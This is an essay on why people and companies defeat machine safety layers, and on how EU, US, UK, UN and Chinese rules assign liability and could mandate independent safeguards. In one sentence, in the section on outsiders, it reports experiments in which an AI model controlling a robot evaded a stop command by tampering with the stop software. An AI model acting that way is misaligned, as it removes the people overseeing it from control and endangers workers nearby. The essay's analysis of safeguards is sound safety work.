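- **Teaching.** The cell gets a set-up mode for work with the gate open. Otto (2019), in the checklist *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, requires such a mode to switch off automatic control, reduce speed or power where possible, and use an enabling device, a control that the worker has to hold for the machine to move.
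- **Checking.** A transparent panel or a camera shows the grinding wheel from outside the fence.
- **Jams.** A better feed prevents most of them. For the rest, a light curtain can replace the gate, which IFA suggests where people need access often. The arm stops when someone steps through, and restarts within seconds once they have left and pressed a reset button outside.

A light curtain needs more room than a gate that stays locked until the arm has stopped. If the arm takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so the curtain must be at least 0.8 m plus a margin beyond the arm's reach.

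With these changes, all five tasks should score zero, but the designer has to check this with the people who do the work. If the set-up mode is so slow that teaching a path takes all afternoon, a bypass has an advantage again and the score goes back to "present".

That score does not measure the likelihood of a bypass, which according to IFA also depends on the people and the company. There is also little evidence on how well such scores predict behaviour. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) reports a trial of a related tool in four Quebec plants. Five safety practitioners applied it to 18 machines and 37 activities, and rated their overall satisfaction with it at 82%. They chose machines whose safeguards people were already bypassing, so the trial could not show whether people leave safeguards in place on machines with low scores.

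### When a company removes the layer

Manufacturers sometimes defeat safeguards themselves or help customers do so. In IFA's survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard at a company they worked for or supervised, mostly during installation and testing. In 19 of the 202 earlier cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the safeguard, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means.

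Neither survey would count a layer that a manufacturer dropped before selling the machine, because no one could bypass it. Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure AI, which includes the claim about the abandoned emergency stop, alleges this kind of removal. According to Bloomberg Law, he claims that Figure dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

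Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports more of Gruendel's allegations. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He says one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says he prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and that the company "gutted" it in the same month it closed a large funding round. He believes this could have misled the investors.

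Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his claims in court. Gruendel has asked for damages and a jury trial. No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported, so they remain allegations.

If the account is accurate, the company had a motive similar to that of the operator with the jammed casting, because safety work was delaying something it wanted sooner. IFA's method scores the tasks of people who use a machine, so it would not have detected deadline pressure on the people developing one.

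Outsiders can also remove a machine's protection, and intruders have attacked the safety controllers of industrial plants. In some experiments, an AI model controlling a robot has evaded a stop command by interfering with the software meant to carry it out. A stop that the main controller can alter is not independent, because it breaks the no-bypass rule.

### What keeps a layer in place

*KANBrief's Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, advises manufacturers to first remove the incentive to bypass safeguards, then make bypassing harder, and then detect it. The evidence for starting with the incentive is indirect but consistent. People bypass light curtains less than gates, and many of the 202 cases involved a job that they had no safe way to do on the machine. But neither German survey counted bypasses before and after a redesign.

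Where a job requires movement with the guard open, the most direct remedy is an authorised maintenance mode, which restricts the layer in a way the designer has planned and keeps other protection in its place. The cell can also be designed not to run automatically until someone has closed the gate and left set-up mode. Nobody then has to remember to restore the interlock, which would address the 69% of cases in which people did not. The mode still has to suit the job. KANBrief notes that people also bypass devices on machines that have safe solutions, usually because these obstruct the view or slow the work.

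Making an interlock harder to bypass, for example with switches that respond only to their own coded counterpart, doesn't remove the reason to bypass it. This may still work well when a bypass offers only a slight advantage. In the invented cell, a stronger switch alone would leave the worker unable to teach the arm a new path, so the company would have to stop changing products or find another way around the interlock.

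In IFA's survey, 66.9% of respondents considered management commitment particularly effective, the second-highest share for any measure. The comparison between tolerant and strict companies also suggests that it helps, subject to the doubts about cause and effect already mentioned. Respondents and IFA's own adviser, Otto, partly disagree about what commitment involves. Nearly half of respondents (48.8%) wanted tougher action after incidents, whereas Otto writes that assigning blame rarely helps find the cause. He wants workers to know whom to contact when they cannot do a job safely, and managers to give priority to fixing the problems they report. Threats of punishment could also make people hide bypasses, so managers would not learn which machines need a redesign.

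"Intelligent safeguards" came first, at 72.4%. The category combined cameras that can tell people from machinery with controls that detect a bypass, so it is unclear how many respondents meant bypass detection. KANBrief describes detection as a plausibility test by the machine's controller. In the invented cell before its redesign, for example, if the controller recorded ten cleared jams in a shift but the gate switch never registered an opening, somebody would almost certainly have bypassed the switch.

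This test relies on the main controller's count of jams, which is acceptable if the test can stop the cell but can never permit movement. A faulty count might hide a bypass or cause a needless stop, but it could not disable a working interlock. Too many needless stops would give people a new reason to tamper. A company could begin by only logging the mismatches, to count suspected bypasses on its machines before and after each change.

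## Who answers for harm when a layer has been removed

Accountability for an injury involves three questions: what happened, who had the duty to prevent it (for example, by keeping an interlock working), and who must compensate the worker or be punished. A log of suspicious gate readings may help answer the first question by showing that someone bypassed the interlock. A separate safety layer can help answer all three, but it also involves more companies, which can blame one another.

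### What a separate layer adds

If a safety layer records its measurements and commands, an investigator can see when it detected a person, what command it sent and whether the brakes responded. A learned main controller may also log its commands, but the reasons for them are much harder to recover.

The speed limit helps investigators establish who failed in their duty, because they can easily check whether a robot went faster than 1 m/s, while proving that it drove "carelessly" is hard. If one named person has to approve every change to the limit, investigators also know whom to ask about it.

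More parts usually mean more companies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a supplier wrote the software update that slowed the robot's reaction and left the protective field 29 cm too small, an integrator (the company that adapts and installs robots for a site) had set the size of the field, and the employer installed the update. The supplier can reply that sizing the field was the integrator's job, the integrator that the field was correct at handover, and the employer that it installed an approved update. Each relied on another, and no one was responsible for the robot's total stopping distance.

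### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does. His argument against extending this to learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to hold people responsible for behaviour that they could not have predicted.
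2. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. It is therefore wrong to hold them responsible for that behaviour.

Matthias does not think that society can realistically give up such machines. It therefore faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The argument's weak point is the meaning of "predict" in its second step. With a working safety layer, a manufacturer can answer for keeping the robot within a limit, such as 1 m/s near people, even if it cannot predict the robot's route. The responsibility gap is then limited to hazards the layer doesn't cover, such as a robot arm mixing bleach with ammonia.

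When someone deliberately removes the layer, it is much clearer who is responsible for later harm. An engineer who deletes a speed limit is responsible if she knew the limit would no longer hold, even if she couldn't foresee what the model would do. If the robot later hits someone at twice the old speed, she cannot excuse herself by saying the model was unpredictable, because that was a reason for having the limit.

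This reasoning requires a decision that can be traced to a person who knew what the layer was for. Tape over a switch rarely shows who put it there, and in the earlier example of the slower reaction time, nobody decided to weaken the layer. At Uber, no single decision removed all the protection. The layer must also have been able to prevent the injury. If a robot runs over a foot that its scanners could never have detected, it makes no difference that somebody had muted them.

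### The moral crumple zone

Even when there is someone to blame, it may be the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish of the Data & Society Research Institute coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the people inside, the nearest operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. *This morning's Observer column*, a blog post about her work, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver in Uber's car.

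We can sometimes calculate how much control someone had. Suppose an employee drives a warehouse robot by joystick at 2 m/s with its scanners muted. If he needs 1.5 seconds to notice a danger and react, the robot travels 3 m before it starts to brake and another 1 m before it stops. The scanners and safety circuit, which react in 0.1 seconds, would have stopped it within 1.2 m. If a colleague steps out 2 m ahead, the robot hits her before an attentive driver could begin to brake. Blaming the driver would then fit Elish's description well, but not if the colleague had been standing in plain view 10 m ahead.

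The Tempe crash falls between these two cases. The operator, the only party convicted, could have braked in time if she had been watching the road, so she had enough control to deserve some of the blame. Uber deserves some too, because it should have planned for automation complacency.

Elish studied several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. Her cases show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does. Good evidence can protect an operator from such blame. At Tyler, the Therac-25 operator and the hospital's physicist reproduced the software error. If they had not, the operator's typing mistake might have looked like the whole explanation.

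### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by a defective product without showing that anyone was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect.

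Several of the rules matter for a robot that has lost a safety layer:

- Software counts as a product, so the developer of a navigation model can be liable as well as the company that built the robot.
- Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
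- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as if they were its manufacturer.

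The defendant can rebut each presumption with evidence. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. In the case of the undersized protective field, if the supplier and the integrator were both liable, the worker would not have to wait for them to settle their dispute.

The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law, also bear on Matthias's argument. According to the pre-publication text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This closes most of the gap for compensation, whatever one thinks about moral blame.

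The "development risk" defence leaves part of the gap open. It lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, even if the manufacturer didn't have it. A company that had removed a speed limit could hardly use this defence, because faster robots are widely known to be more dangerous.

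### When and where the rules apply

The new Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its original text left products from 9 December covered by neither the Directive nor the 1985 law it replaces, but a correction in May 2026 closed that gap. Two identical robots sold on 8 and 9 December therefore come under different laws. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a later modification or update may bring the older robot under the new law.

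Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the Irish government said it would meet the deadline.

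A private person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company, so a worker in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or weaker, but it leaves some choices open. Finland, for example, will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", so courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

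### One injury, four versions

Suppose a warehouse robot, sold in the EU in 2027, has a safety-rated limit of 1 m/s near the packing stations. Someone removes the limit. The robot is moving at 2 m/s when a worker steps out from behind a rack 0.8 m ahead and freezes. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 2 m/s², hits her at about 1.3 m/s and breaks her leg. At 1 m/s, it would have stopped within 0.35 m, leaving 0.45 m between them.

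The worker has to show that removing the limit caused or worsened her injury, no matter who removed it. Whether it did depends on how far away she was when she stepped out. Between 0.35 m and 1.2 m, the limit would have prevented the collision. At 0.3 m, the robot would have hit her anyway, but at about 0.45 m/s instead of 1.9 m/s, so removing the limit would have made her injury worse without causing the collision. The best evidence is a log of the robot's speed and the scanner's distance readings.

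The rest of her case depends on who removed the limit.

| Who removed the limit | What the worker has to prove | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, through an update | The updated robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect | The manufacturer's release notes and tests; the robot's log of installed versions |
| The integrator, before handover | The change was a substantial modification, the manufacturer had not authorised it, and it made the robot defective | The manufacturer's first risk assessment; the integrator's settings before and after |
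| The employer | The same, and that the employer then put the robot into service; otherwise, a breach of its duties under national law | A log of changes with personal logins; the work order or email requesting the change |
| The worker herself | The robot was defective anyway, for example because the limit was too easy to remove | The manufacturer's assessment of foreseeable misuse; earlier complaints about the robot's speed |

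The injured person probably has her easiest case against the manufacturer. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control. She does not have to find out which engineer approved the update or why. That information matters more to a prosecutor, or to a company that wants to prevent the same mistake.

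To claim against the integrator, she first has to show that the change was "substantial". Product safety rules decide this if they set a threshold. If they don't, the change must alter the robot's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Doubling the speed clearly increases the risk. But if the manufacturer had offered 2 m/s as a setting and assessed it, the change would not be substantial under this test. Her better claim might then be against the manufacturer, for offering a dangerous setting.

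She also has to show that the manufacturer did not agree to the change. A modification it authorised remains within its control, so which company is liable could depend on a single email. If she sues only the integrator, she may need a risk assessment held by the manufacturer. German courts will be able to order third parties, including suppliers, to disclose such evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a third party refuses, the court may penalise it but does not presume the robot was defective.

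The Directive is unclear about whether an employer that alters its own robot is liable. Someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer only if they then supply it to others or put it into service. The employer supplies the robot to nobody. The European Union's definition of putting into service covers only the first use of a product that had not been placed on the market before, and the manufacturer had already sold this robot. On a literal reading, the employer is not liable under the Directive.

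The recitals support the opposite reading. Under one, a substantially modified product counts as new. Under another, on changes made through software, the product counts as supplied or put into service when the modification is made. Until a court decides which reading is correct, the Directive may not cover the person most likely to have ordered the change.

The worker could still get compensation in other ways. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance covers work injuries regardless of fault. In return, she generally cannot sue her employer unless it caused the injury deliberately. The insurer can try to recover its costs from an employer that was grossly negligent, and a written order to remove the speed limit would be strong evidence of that.

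A court may reduce or refuse compensation to a worker who removed the limit herself. She also has to show that the robot was defective to begin with. Her best argument is that the manufacturer should have expected people to remove the limit. The European Union's recitals include some misuse in "reasonably foreseeable use", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. Deliberate tampering goes further than a lapse, but it is arguably foreseeable on a machine that scores "high" for the incentive to bypass its protection.

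The log also has to show that she was the one who changed the setting. If everyone at the site uses the same password, it could have been a colleague on the night shift. This matters because a colleague's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective robot. Neither does an intruder's use of a security flaw, such as the default passwords on MiR's older robots. Messages from a supervisor asking for faster deliveries would matter too, since the German surveys found that managers often tolerate bypassing.

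If the law required the speed limit, a defect would be easier to prove in all four versions. The worker could show that the limit was missing, and the court would presume that the robot was defective. Without that requirement, she may need experts to argue about how much safety people are entitled to expect. This is a reason to require an independent layer even if nobody knows exactly how many accidents it prevents.

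### How US law differs

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In a strict product liability claim, they have to prove that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, but not that the defendant was careless. A claim over an update that removed a speed limit years after the sale may therefore fit negligence better.

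A manufacturer can have a strong defence if a customer changed the machine. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a customer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a young worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable under negligence or strict product liability, because the customer had substantially altered the machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court decided that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

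The employer usually pays through workers' compensation, which does not depend on fault but generally prevents the worker from suing the employer for negligence. In New York, a worker injured because her employer removed a robot's speed limit might therefore have no negligence claim against the employer and only a weak claim against the manufacturer.

### Event recorders

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if robots carried something like an aircraft's flight recorder. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed this in 2017 under the name "ethical black box", a device that would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. For the worker with the broken leg, a useful recorder would need to store:

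- the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest object
- each command from the safety layer, and when the brakes responded
- the limits in force and the software version
- each change to those limits, with the login of the person who made it

The recorder also has to take readings often enough. A robot moving at 2 m/s that logs once a second travels 2 m between entries, which is too far to tell whether the worker stepped out 0.3 m or 0.8 m ahead, and so whether the limit would have prevented the collision. At 100 readings a second, the robot travels only 2 cm between entries. Recording 20 four-byte numbers at that rate takes about 290 megabytes over a ten-hour shift, so storage is not a serious obstacle unless the robot also records video.

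The recorder, like the safety layer, should be independent of the main controller. If the main controller writes the log, a fault or an intruder that disables the speed limit might also falsify the log. A separate recorder that can read the safety layer's signals but cannot send commands avoids much of this problem. If someone tapes down a gate switch, the recorder would still log the gate as closed unless it compared the switch with other evidence. It would also record people at work, who need some protection against employers using the data for general surveillance.

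The Directive does not itself require logging equipment. According to its recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging equipment that another law requires. If no law requires it, a missing log may simply leave the worker with less evidence.

### China's register of humanoid robots

China has begun by identifying individual robots. On 22 May 2026, a standards committee backed by the industry ministry launched a platform for tracking humanoids, Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026) reported. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a service that covers research, manufacturing, market approval, sales, maintenance, decommissioning and recycling. The service can give each robot a unique identity, and the city expects "ID cards" to follow.

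The identity is a 29-digit code. Guangming Daily (2026) reported that people would be able to scan a robot's card with a phone to see its manufacturer, model and production date. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that more than 28,000 robots of 200 models already had codes, and that the system logs joint wear, battery status and AI training data.

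It is less clear whether manufacturers must take part. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes the code as mandatory under a new specification, but the city government says only that the platform "enables" robots to receive an identity. Neither specifies a penalty for selling a robot without a code.

A register like this would help most when a stranger's robot injures someone in the street, because the victim could find out who made it. Joint wear might also show that a robot needed maintenance. But none of the published descriptions mentions safety limits, changes to them or interventions by a safety layer. In the warehouse example, the code would identify the robot's manufacturer, which the employer already knows, but not who removed the speed limit.

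## What the law requires now and what a mandate could specify

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require new machines sold in the EU to record changes to their safety software. Published descriptions of China's register do not mention recording such changes. The regulation covers warehouse robots, robot arms and humanoids, but not cars or machines specially designed for the military or for temporary use in research laboratories. There is no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG.

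The Regulation requires some specific protective devices and otherwise sets results that a machine must achieve. It contains no general duty to make a safety layer independent of the main controller.

### Machines in the European Union

The rule for autonomous mobile machines comes closest to requiring a second safety layer. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. The warehouse robot's scanners would meet the detection requirement.

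A camera and neural network shared with the navigation software might also meet this requirement, but the manufacturer would still have to comply with the rule that a fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. This is difficult if one fault can make the robot both drive towards a person and fail to detect them. The Regulation therefore gives manufacturers a reason to separate person detection from navigation, but does not require it.

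Other requirements deal with problems described earlier:

| Situation | What the Regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the software or its settings | The machine collects evidence of the change, legitimate or not, and can show which safety software is installed |
| A robot learns while it works | It stays within its "defined task and movement space" and cannot change its settings in a way that could create a hazard |
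| A wireless link fails | The failure does not lead to a hazardous situation |
| A guard gets in the way of work | It is not easy to bypass, obstructs the view as little as possible and leaves room for essential work |
| A worker needs the machine to move with its protection off | A selector blocks all other modes and allows hazardous movement only at reduced risk, while the worker holds a control, and never in response to the machine's own sensors; otherwise, other measures make the work area safe |

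The duty to collect evidence covers software, settings and the hardware that gives access to them, but it would not cover a physical bypass such as a piece of tape on a gate switch.

Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also let a person supervise it remotely. The supervisor can only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the area. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. It must still perform its safety functions by itself, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the supervisor to brake in time.

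The Regulation requires two kinds of log. One covers interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and must remain available for five years after each upload. The other covers the safety-related decisions made by the software of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, and these records must be kept for one year. Both are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. It is unclear whether an injured worker could use them in a claim for compensation.

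According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess six categories of machinery before sale, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning and machines with such systems built in. A manufacturer can avoid this assessment by using a learned model only for planning and a conventional scanner circuit for stopping, which gives it a financial reason to build a separate safety layer even though the law does not require one.

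However, the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Gowling WLG takes the rule to cover any machine learning in a safety function, but a manufacturer could argue that a neural network is not self-evolving if its training ends before the sale. If a court agreed, a learned component that fails to recognise yellow vests could reach the market without outside assessment.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

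The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

Machines are no longer in that second group. The omnibus moved them to a part of the AI Act where only a few of the Act's provisions apply, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The omnibus left the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements unchanged but requires the European Commission to add new ones for high-risk AI, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and incident reports. Until then, manufacturers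 can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this arrangement. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and keeps no record of why. The article argues that no equivalent AI-specific duties will apply to machines until the Commission acts.

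That is correct for training data, but it overstates the gap in record-keeping. From January 2027, the forklift's manufacturer would have to keep a year of records and obtain an outside assessment if the braking system counts as self-evolving. Machines would also be covered no later than lifts or medical devices if the Commission meets its deadline. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

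The definition of a safety component could also cause problems. Under the omnibus, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only assists the user or improves performance. A manufacturer might therefore describe emergency braking as driver assistance. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, systems whose failure could endanger health and safety still count, which should limit such relabeling.

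The AI Act leaves the second layer optional even where its full duties apply. Article 14 requires that a person can halt a high-risk system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 15, robustness "may" come from redundancy, such as a backup plan.

### What the standards add

Standards turn general duties into numbers. They are voluntary in the EU, but a machine built to a standard that the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Manufacturers that don't follow such a standard must prove in their own way that their machines meet those requirements.

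ISO 13849, the main standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from performance level *a* to *e*. Level *d* means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Omron's personnel detection, at 6.33 × 10⁻⁷, falls within this range. In a warehouse with 50 such robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, personnel detection would fail dangerously about once every five years. A failure would hurt someone only if they were in the robot's way before anybody noticed the fault.

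The rate covers hardware failures. For software, ISO 13849 requires a disciplined development process but gives no failure rate, so level *d* does not show how often a neural network will miss a person.

The standard also has a checklist for common-cause failures in systems with two channels. A design needs 65 of 100 points to pass, and using different technologies in the two channels earns 20. A design with two identical channels can therefore pass if it earns enough points from other measures, such as protection against electrical interference and dirt.

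ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies these ideas to industrial robots and the cells around them. The safety functions it covers include emergency and protective stops, speed limits and enabling devices. By default, the 2011 edition required level *d* and a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The new edition states the requirements for individual functions more explicitly and distinguishes between classes of robot. A separate standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless trucks, including robots that carry pallets.

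Humanoids fit none of these well. The ISO standard for robots that must actively balance is due by mid-2028, almost a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until then, a manufacturer that wants to sell a walking robot in the EU must meet binding requirements without a dedicated standard to follow.

### Road vehicles

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which sets requirements specifically for automated driving software. Companies that operate automated cars must report certain crashes to NHTSA. The closest requirement to a mandatory second layer is Standard No. 127, issued in 2024 with an original deadline of September 2029. It requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that can avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It also includes tests for false activation,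 in which the car drives over a steel plate and between parked cars. But the standard does not require the braking to be independent of the car's other driving software.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for how self-driving cars must drive. The government can authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the safety principles used to judge this must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. A named company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information can be an offence for that company. The government expects the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027.

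The United Nations adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. They require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and a device that stores safety data, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences. None of these requirements obliges manufacturers to fit a separate safety layer.

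According to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the rules exist in two identical versions. One is for countries in a 1958 agreement, which recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the other version, which has no such recognition. Countries that vote for it must consider the rules under their own procedures but need not adopt them. A UN official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

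### Three ways to write a mandate

Legislators who wanted to go further could require the second safety layer itself, set a performance target or require a safety case. These options would work very differently for the warehouse robot that moves at 2 m/s.

A rule that prescribes the layer might require a laser scanner with its own power supply and a circuit that stops the motors when anyone enters the protective field. An inspector could check the wiring, walk a test dummy into the field and finish within hours. The manufacturer could still comply with a field that is 29 cm too small, or with a scanner that stops the robot for plastic film so often that workers bypass it. The rule would also fix the design. If it required separate speed sensors, for example, manufacturers could not use Siemens' method of replacing them with software, even if someone proved that method equally safe.

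A performance target leaves the design open. For example, it might allow the robot to fail to stop for a person no more than once in 100,000 encounters. Showing that the robot meets this target would take roughly 300,000 encounters without a failure, and the regulator would check the results. Ten robots running day and night, each with one staged encounter a minute, would finish in three weeks, but they might have to start again after every update.

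Manufacturers could meet the target by training the robot to recognise the test dummy, or by leaving out situations where people are hard to see. A target per hour of operation would be even easier to exploit. A robot that meets one person an hour has a tenth as many chances to fail as one that meets ten, so moving a robot to a quieter aisle would improve its score without any change to its software.

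Under a safety-case rule, the manufacturer has to argue that the robot is safe enough and supply the evidence, and the regulator judges the argument. The draft UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to Japan's representative in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. This approach can cover hazards that nobody thought to write into a rule, such as running 50 robots on a network built for 20.

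A safety case can also be mere paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had prepared its safety case between 2001 and 2005 without properly identifying the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator needs experts with enough time to challenge such assumptions, and those experts may be hard to find for a new kind of robot.

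A safety-case rule could also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of a safety case over more robots. Suppose a thorough safety case costs €600,000 for each design, while a separate layer adds €3,000 to each robot. A manufacturer that sells 1,000 robots of one design would pay €3 million for the layers, so the safety case would be cheaper unless it showed that the robots needed the layers anyway. For a manufacturer that sells fewer than 200, the layers would be cheaper.

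A regulator could avoid some of these problems by requiring certain properties instead of specific parts. For example, every motor command would have to pass through the safety layer, and no fault in the main controller could disable that layer. A tester would feed false data to the navigation computer, or crash it, and check that the robot still stopped for a person. Siemens' method would be legal if it passed. The undersized field would still need a separate check, such as measuring the actual stopping distance after each update.

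### Can a rule define the safe state?

For a fenced robot arm, a rule can simply require the motors to lose power when something goes wrong. A household humanoid that takes spoken instructions may be holding a pan of hot oil at that moment, and no one can list all the tasks its owner might give it. The Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined task, but a manufacturer could define the task as "housework", which would exclude very little.

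A rule could define the safe state by the robot's physical condition instead of its task. For example, the safety layer could check whether the robot is balanced, whether it is holding anything and whether anyone is within reach. These three yes-or-no checks have eight possible combinations of results, and the manufacturer could submit a response to each one for approval. If the robot is balanced, holding something and near a person, it might freeze and keep its grip. If it is losing its balance with nobody near, it might kneel. The list stays the same however many tasks the robot learns, but choosing the right response depends on accurate sensors.

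Stopping the robot works for dangers that come from its movement, but it does not make anyone safe once the robot has mixed bleach with ammonia. A rule would have to prevent the mixing, perhaps by forbidding the robot to handle chemicals unless a separate system has identified them.

A two-legged robot that collapses when it loses power also appears to break two rules in the Machinery Regulation. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and machines must be stable enough not to fall over. However, where current technology makes an objective of the Regulation impossible to meet, the machine only has to come as close as it can. This exception may allow humanoids onto the market, but regulators would have to decide how close they must come.

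### A rule on removal

Some laws already restrict the removal of a safety layer. In the United States, manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses generally may not knowingly disable equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard. This rule would not have stopped Uber from switching off Volvo's emergency braking in 2018, because no federal standard required that braking system. The rule also does not apply to owners who alter their own cars.

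In the EU, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new protective equipment that involves altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If an employer doubled a robot's speed but fixed barriers were enough to deal with the added risk, the change might not count, because the control system could stay as it was. The same threshold could also determine who is liable for an injury under the EU's product liability rules.

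A rule on removing a second safety layer could start with who approves the change, and that person should not be someone who gains from faster production. Approval also has to be quick for routine jobs, because if it takes 20 minutes and clearing a jam takes four, people will bypass the layer without approval. The rule could treat a built-in maintenance mode as approved in advance, provided it ends automatically, and require a signature only for lasting changes.

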